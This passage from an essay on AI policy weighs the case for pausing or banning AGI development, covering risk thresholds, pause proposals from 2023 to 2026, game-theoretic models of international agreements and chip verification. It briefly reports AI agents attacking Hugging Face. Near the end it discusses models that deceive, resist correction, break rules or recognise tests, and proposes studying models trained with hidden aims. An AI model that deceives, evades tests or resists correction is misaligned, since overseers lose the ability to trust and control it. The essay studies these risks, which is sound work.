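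However, a right against all risk would be absurd. Every driver puts pedestrians in some danger, and any flight could crash into a house. Most people accept these risks because they are tiny, nearly everyone benefits from driving and flying, and the law sets limits on both. By these standards, a 5% chance of killing everyone is far too high, but a one-in-a-billion chance would be lower than many risks that people already impose on one another. The objection stops being convincing somewhere between these figures, but philosophers have no agreed way of determining where.

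### Why the case for delay is not a case for a permanent ban

Most arguments for delay apply only while delay makes AGI safer. For existing people, waiting stops being worthwhile once the deaths during another year outweigh the reduction in risk. A permanent ban would be better for them than an eventual launch only if the risk never fell below the now-or-never threshold, which is 97% if all years count equally and 44% if each year counts for 3% less than the one before. This reasoning can support a ban for someone who is nearly certain that AGI would kill everyone and that no amount of research could change this, but not for someone who puts the risk at 10%.

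The impersonal view allows a much longer delay, but it doesn't support a permanent ban either. Humanity faces other dangers, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, and an aligned superintelligence might protect against them. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Binder that compares these dangers with the risk of launching. If they carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, if AGI would remove them, and if safety research cuts the risk from AGI by 10% a year, waiting is worthwhile until that risk falls to about 0.9%, after which each year would add more danger than it removed. Reaching that point would take about 16 years from a starting risk of 5%, and about 27 years from 16.2%.

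A permanent ban also gives up whatever good AGI would have done. Suppose a human future without AGI would be worth a fraction *w* of one with safe AGI, and a catastrophic launch would leave nothing of value. A ban is then better than a launch only if the risk of catastrophe is above 1 − *w*. That threshold is 1% if people could achieve 99% of the same good without AGI, and 50% if they could achieve only half of it. Someone who supports delay because the future could be astronomically large will find it hard to support a ban that might prevent most of that future, unless humanity could reach it with narrower tools.

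Objections based on precaution and rights don't support a permanent ban by themselves, because they weaken as the risk falls and the evidence improves. A permanent ban needs a reason that would still hold if AI became safer. Teslo's argument for self-government is one, since it applies even to a superintelligence that would never hurt anybody. Anyone who makes that argument should still admit that people could die because of the ban.

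A delay might also become permanent without anyone deciding to make it so. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. Each time the launch date arrived, the danger would be immediate and the benefits distant, so people might postpone it again. The people deciding might also always be those who are neither old nor ill and would personally prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would normally prevent a permanent delay, but that one could happen if a single authority controlled the technology. Supporters of a delay can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on what evidence would end it.

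## What kind of halt the arguments would support

If a delay is worthwhile only while it makes AGI safer, people who want a halt have to specify what should stop, who would check, and what would allow work to resume. The main proposals since 2023 differ on all of these points:

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months | Companies, voluntarily | The end of the six months |
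| Aguirre's limits, 2025 | Systems that need more than a set amount of computing power | No fixed term | Governments | Adequate science and institutions, and a deliberate decision by humanity |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft, November 2025 | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A coalition led by the United States and China | A way to build superintelligence without catastrophic risk |
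| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Not specified | Governments, with tools they have yet to develop | Not specified |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Use of a much stronger model to help build the next one | Perhaps 60 to 90 days each time | The US government | The end of the wait, unless the government blocks further training |
| OpenAI's limits, November 2026 | Models that exceed human ability by more than an agreed amount | Until companies raise the limit | AI companies, by agreement | Evidence of adequate safeguards |

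The Future of Life Institute published the 2023 letter, and more than 30,000 people signed it. AI companies ignored it, according to *Pause Advocacy*, a wiki article. The signatories asked for a six-month pause, but they also wrote that developers should build powerful systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive", and nobody could promise that six months would be enough to gain that confidence. The 2025 statement, which tens of thousands of people signed, sets no end date. It would keep the halt in place until there is "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Under the second condition, companies could not build a superintelligence that scientists trusted but most people rejected.

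Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, try to turn that statement into a treaty. The statement covers only superintelligence, so a company could still build an AGI that automated AI research and produced a superintelligence soon afterwards. Their draft would therefore stop development before such an AGI was built. It would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring above 10²². People could go on using existing models, including some that exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone could download in 2025, took about four and five times as much computing power to train as the limit allows. Developers get more out of the same computing power every year, so the draft would also restrict research on AI algorithms.

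Scher and colleagues thought this would be enough if governments adopted it at once, but warned that further progress could weaken it. A year later, the models that people could keep using are much better at AI research, so a halt on the same terms would leave people with tools that are more dangerous.

Aguirre also wants limits on computing power, but his would leave companies free to develop Tool AI. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of his essay, he argues that a race to AGI can end in only four ways: someone stops it, one side wins and stops the others, the racers destroy one another's ability to continue, or several of them reach superintelligence at about the same time. He doubts that anyone could win safely, because a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose would have a strong reason to attack first.

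In 2026 AI companies themselves began asking for restraint. In June, Anthropic called for a global agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, AI development (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). The 1,224 employees of leading AI companies who signed the July letter were more cautious. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, stresses that they wanted these tools for future use and were not asking anyone to slow down yet.

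By November, Amodei was calling a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He wants laws that require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside companies, and a wait before a much stronger model helps to build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. The choice between a slowdown and a stop depends largely on whether Amodei is right about this.

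OpenAI's proposal goes further in one respect. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's leaders think even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. Measuring how far a system exceeds people is difficult. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist suggested using how well a model predicts text. But a model can become much better at carrying out long tasks without becoming much better at predicting text, so a company could stay within such a limit and still build something dangerous.

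Both companies' proposals are mainly about control. Under Amodei's rules, AI could still replace most workers and make its owners enormously powerful, only somewhat later.

### When a pause makes AGI safer

During a pause, companies stop building more dangerous systems, but the systems they have already built remain in use. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a mathematical model of this trade-off. In words, his formula for the value of one more month of pause is:

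(share of later danger that the month's safety research removes × danger still ahead) − danger of standing still

The danger still ahead is the total that would build up if development continued to the end. The danger of standing still for a month is the danger from existing systems during that month. Gan measures both as hazard, which adds up from month to month. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of 1.386.

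In his main example, development from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks takes 18 months at full speed. It carries a 75% risk, which corresponds to a cumulative danger of 1.386 (−ln 0.25). Safety research reduces later danger at a rate of 0.086 a month, while pausing at the start adds about 0.002 a month. The first month of a pause therefore reduces the total danger by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. A year of research reduces the danger still ahead from 1.386 to 0.493, and a year of waiting adds 0.018. The total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% risk, down from 75% without the pause.

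This shows how the formula works and is not evidence that a year's pause would help that much. Both percentages are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts, and Gan chose the research rate that would turn the first into the second. If research during the pause achieved half as much, the calculated risk would be about 57%. If it achieved nothing, the risk would be nearly 76%, slightly higher than with no pause, because people would have spent an extra year exposed to existing systems.

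The model compares building AGI now with building it later, but not with never building it, so that result doesn't mean that people should go ahead when safety research is failing. If research could not reduce a 75% risk, a pause would be pointless, but building AGI would still make sense only if the benefits were worth the risk.

What companies do during a pause therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. If they used the computing power that normally goes into stronger models for safety research instead, the risk in Gan's example would fall to 15%. It would fall much less if they only served customers.

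Bostrom prefers a late pause because researchers could learn more from a finished system. In Gan's main example, the best time to pause is at the start. If safety research continues at its ordinary rate, a pause that begins in about month 16 or later does more harm than good, because the existing system is already very dangerous and little development remains that new knowledge could make safer. A late start is clearly better only when stronger systems make safety research three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early no longer applies. Even then, waiting until month nine lowers the risk only from 30% to 27%. If people are unsure when to pause, starting too early seems less harmful than starting too late.

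A government could limit the danger directly instead of fixing a date. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests, as an example, requiring each company to keep the existential risk it creates below 1% a month, as estimated by outside assessors. This would let safer companies move faster. But a monthly limit can still permit a lot of risk in total. If three companies each ran a 1% risk each month for 30 months, the chance that at least one of them would cause a catastrophe would be about 59%.

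A government might also promise that the limit would delay AI by no more than a year, so that a foreign rival could not catch up. In Gan's example, that leaves 30 months to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, this would take at least 17 months at the assumed rate. At half that rate it would take at least 34 months, and the government would have to break one of its promises. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so nobody knows whether a government could keep both promises.

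### How long an agreement could last

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies a similar model to two rival countries, one of them six months behind the other. Computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause. Both countries keep doing safety research, though the follower's is half as productive, and neither cheats. Gan also assumes that the danger from both countries ends when one of them completes the most advanced system, perhaps because it uses that system to protect everyone. The chance of catastrophe is then:

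| What the countries do | If full-speed development takes 18 months | If it takes 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| The leader pauses alone for about 12 months | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 26% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10% |

The risk depends heavily on when the danger is assumed to end. If the follower's system remains dangerous until the follower completes its own development, a 24-month mutual pause leaves a 79% risk instead of 7% when development takes 18 months. If that assumption is closer to the truth, a pause would have to come with help for the follower's safety research. In one of Gan's cases without an agreement, such help cut the risk from 90% to 35%.

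In Gan's model, a country that leads by six months and pauses alone has about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. The follower makes about 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader, and it has less and less to learn once the leader stops. If better security halved the rate at which the follower learned from the leader, the leader could pause for about 15 months. For the United States and China, Scher and colleagues estimate that the rival would overtake sooner, after around six months. A unilateral pause could therefore be useful, but it couldn't last for the decades that the draft treaty might require.

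Other ways of slowing down unilaterally can make things worse. In Gan's model, a monthly risk limit on the leader raises the global risk from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing. The limit slows the leader mostly near the end, when its systems are most capable, and the follower then reaches the same dangerous level. This is a strong reason not to rely on the AI Futures Project's risk limit in only one country. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the group also recommended a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which might spread development over a decade or so.

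An agreement between the two countries also has a time limit. Suppose both stop at their present levels, and the follower later starts a secret project. Because its computing power grows every month, it could catch up in 12 months if it started the project at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two. The leader would have less time to discover the project and respond, so the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating as the pause continues. Eventually the burden of monitoring outweighs the gains from cooperating.

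Under the costs and benefits Gan assumes, a planned three-year pause would hold for 18.9 months. It could run its full length if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would never agree to it if monitoring cost twice as much. A 24-month pause might survive at the original cost, because from about month 17 a secret project would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. Gan invented the values that the two governments place on winning and surviving, so these dates shouldn't be taken as forecasts. The longer pause fails in this model because growing computing power shortens the time a secret project needs to catch up. Limiting that growth would stop the time from shrinking, so a long halt should cover new chips as well as new models.

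An agreement is harder to maintain between more evenly matched countries. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the start, and no agreement would hold at the original cost of monitoring. Governments that want an agreement therefore have a reason to make one while one side is still clearly ahead. The AI Futures Project's longer plan, which Gan describes, has the two countries agree in 2029 and pause from 2035 to 2040. A five-year pause would need much cheaper monitoring than in his main example, or strict control of chips.

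### Rivals who cheat

Short halts do happen, even though companies and governments often say that they can't slow down because their rivals won't. OpenAI paused its own model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). These delays were short enough that neither company risked much of its position. A halt of several years would need a way to check that everyone else had stopped too.

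The best reason to think this is possible is that advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from very few manufacturers. Scher and colleagues would have governments find existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and track new ones from the factory. Their proposal would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored building. Inspectors would visit at first, and devices built into the chips might later do some of the checking.

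This is far more than the biological weapons treaty had when the Soviet Union broke it, but it leaves gaps. Inspectors can tell training a model from running one more easily than they can tell safety research from research that makes models stronger. As algorithms improve, smaller groups of chips also become dangerous, and chip inspections can't detect ideas for better algorithms. The draft would rely partly on whistleblowers and interviews with researchers to find forbidden research, and those methods are much weaker than chip inspections.

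Inspections don't have to be perfect to discourage cheating. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of discovering a secret project in time is enough at the start of the pause, because a country that got caught would end up in a race that neither side wanted. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. When the danger is extinction, most people would want far better odds, which would require more monitoring.

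Two countries also can't indefinitely prevent others from building AGI. Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They propose offering other countries access to safe AI for joining, imposing sanctions on those that refuse, and disrupting dangerous projects if nothing else works. Using force could start the kind of war that Aguirre fears the race itself could cause, so disruption is hard to defend unless the evidence of danger is very strong.

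### A sudden jump when the halt ends

The AI Futures Project shares Bostrom's worry that AI could advance suddenly after a pause, because companies could use all the chips that had piled up during it. At the growth rate Gan assumes, computing power would increase about 1,000-fold over a five-year pause.

Gan finds that a jump can reduce risk. In one case, a 12-month pause lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even though safety research achieves nothing, because the company afterwards spends less time at each dangerous level. But he assumes that a given advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year. People who worry about a jump have a good argument against that assumption. Developers need time to test one system before they build the next, and the incidents of 2026 showed that they can miss serious problems even at the present pace.

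The better reply is that a halt can end gradually. Governments could limit the number of new chips during the halt, then raise the limit on training a little at a time. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train larger models, although they would still want many for serving customers. The objection applies most to a short pause with a fixed end date and no limit on chips, like the one proposed in the 2023 letter.

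### Enforcement powers that governments could abuse

An authority that can find and shut down every large computer could also use that power against its critics. Scher and colleagues admit that their draft creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the current course carries more. An executive council would run the proposed authority, and its first members would be the American and Chinese governments. Inspections could also expose trade secrets and military information.

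How serious this is depends on what the authority controls. Chip inspections would mostly affect data centers, and few individuals own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. Restrictions on research are more troubling because they would limit what people may study and publish, and officials could stretch a vague definition of dangerous research to cover work they disliked. A halt that relied mainly on controlling chips would be less open to abuse, but also easier to evade as algorithms improved.

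Supporters of a halt can reply that AGI would give governments much more power over their citizens than inspectors could. This reply holds only if the halt applies to governments too. If the two leading countries stopped everyone else but secretly kept developing AGI in military laboratories, they would have both the powers of enforcement and AGI. Each would therefore need the right to inspect the other's military sites, which is probably the hardest part of any such treaty to negotiate.

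Requiring legislatures to renew the powers every few years would help prevent abuse and make the halt less likely to become permanent through neglect. It would also give opponents regular chances to end the halt before anyone had made AGI safer.

### Companies that might use safety to shut out competitors

When AI companies ask for regulation, critics suspect the companies want to protect themselves. After Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance or was using frightening scenarios as marketing. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

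In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) answers that he signed the July letter simply because he agreed with it, and believes everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant what they said. He may be right about the signatories, but sincere people can still propose rules that happen to favor their employers.

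The details of a rule are a better guide to whom it would favor than anyone's motives are. Expensive audits for every developer would hurt small companies most. A limit on the most powerful models would hurt the leading companies most, because their rivals could catch up while they waited. The draft treaty would leave training below 10²² operations unrestricted, so it would barely affect most small developers. Amodei's rules apply to frontier companies, which makes the accusation less convincing, but a company in the lead could still benefit if everyone had to slow down equally and nobody could overtake it. Independent assessors, rather than the companies, should therefore decide who may proceed.

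### What evidence would justify ending a halt

The two conditions in the 2025 statement are reasonable but vague. Scientists never agree completely, and the statement doesn't specify how many must be convinced or how to measure public support. Without clearer tests, supporters of AGI could announce too early that the conditions were met, and opponents could reject any evidence.

Gan's analysis suggests measuring how much safety research reduces danger and how well its results carry over to stronger systems. Developers could predict in writing how often a new, somewhat stronger model would deceive people, resist correction or break rules, and outsiders could then check those predictions. One success would prove little, but if the predictions held for several generations of models, and nobody had adjusted the methods after seeing the results, there would be much better reason to trust predictions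 about the next generation.

These tests would be convincing only if the models couldn't recognize them, or if researchers could identify a model's aims without relying on its behavior. To test such methods, one team could train models with hidden aims, some harmful and some harmless, and a second team could try to identify each model's aim without being told it. If the second team regularly missed the harmful ones, good behavior in ordinary tests would be weak evidence that a much stronger system was safe.

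Assessors would also have to agree on how low the risk should be. Bostrom's calculations show that people who count only those now alive could reasonably accept a higher risk than people who also count future generations. A government should set the standard before the results arrive, because a company with a finished AGI would have a strong incentive to argue for a looser one.

Technical evidence alone wouldn't answer the objections to AGI that hold even if people can control it. Public consent, for example, would require a decision such as a vote in an elected legislature after a public debate, rather than a poll, because poll results vary widely with the wording. In a country without free elections, it is hard to see what would count as consent.

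Some evidence would justify ending a halt even though AGI was still dangerous. If inspectors found that a rival was months from completing a secret system and nobody could stop it, a country that kept waiting might only ensure that the rival finished first. A long period without progress in safety research would remove the main reason for waiting, but it would also suggest that nobody knew how to build AGI safely. Someone who had accepted the halt only to buy time would then have to decide whether to accept the risk of building AGI or support a ban.
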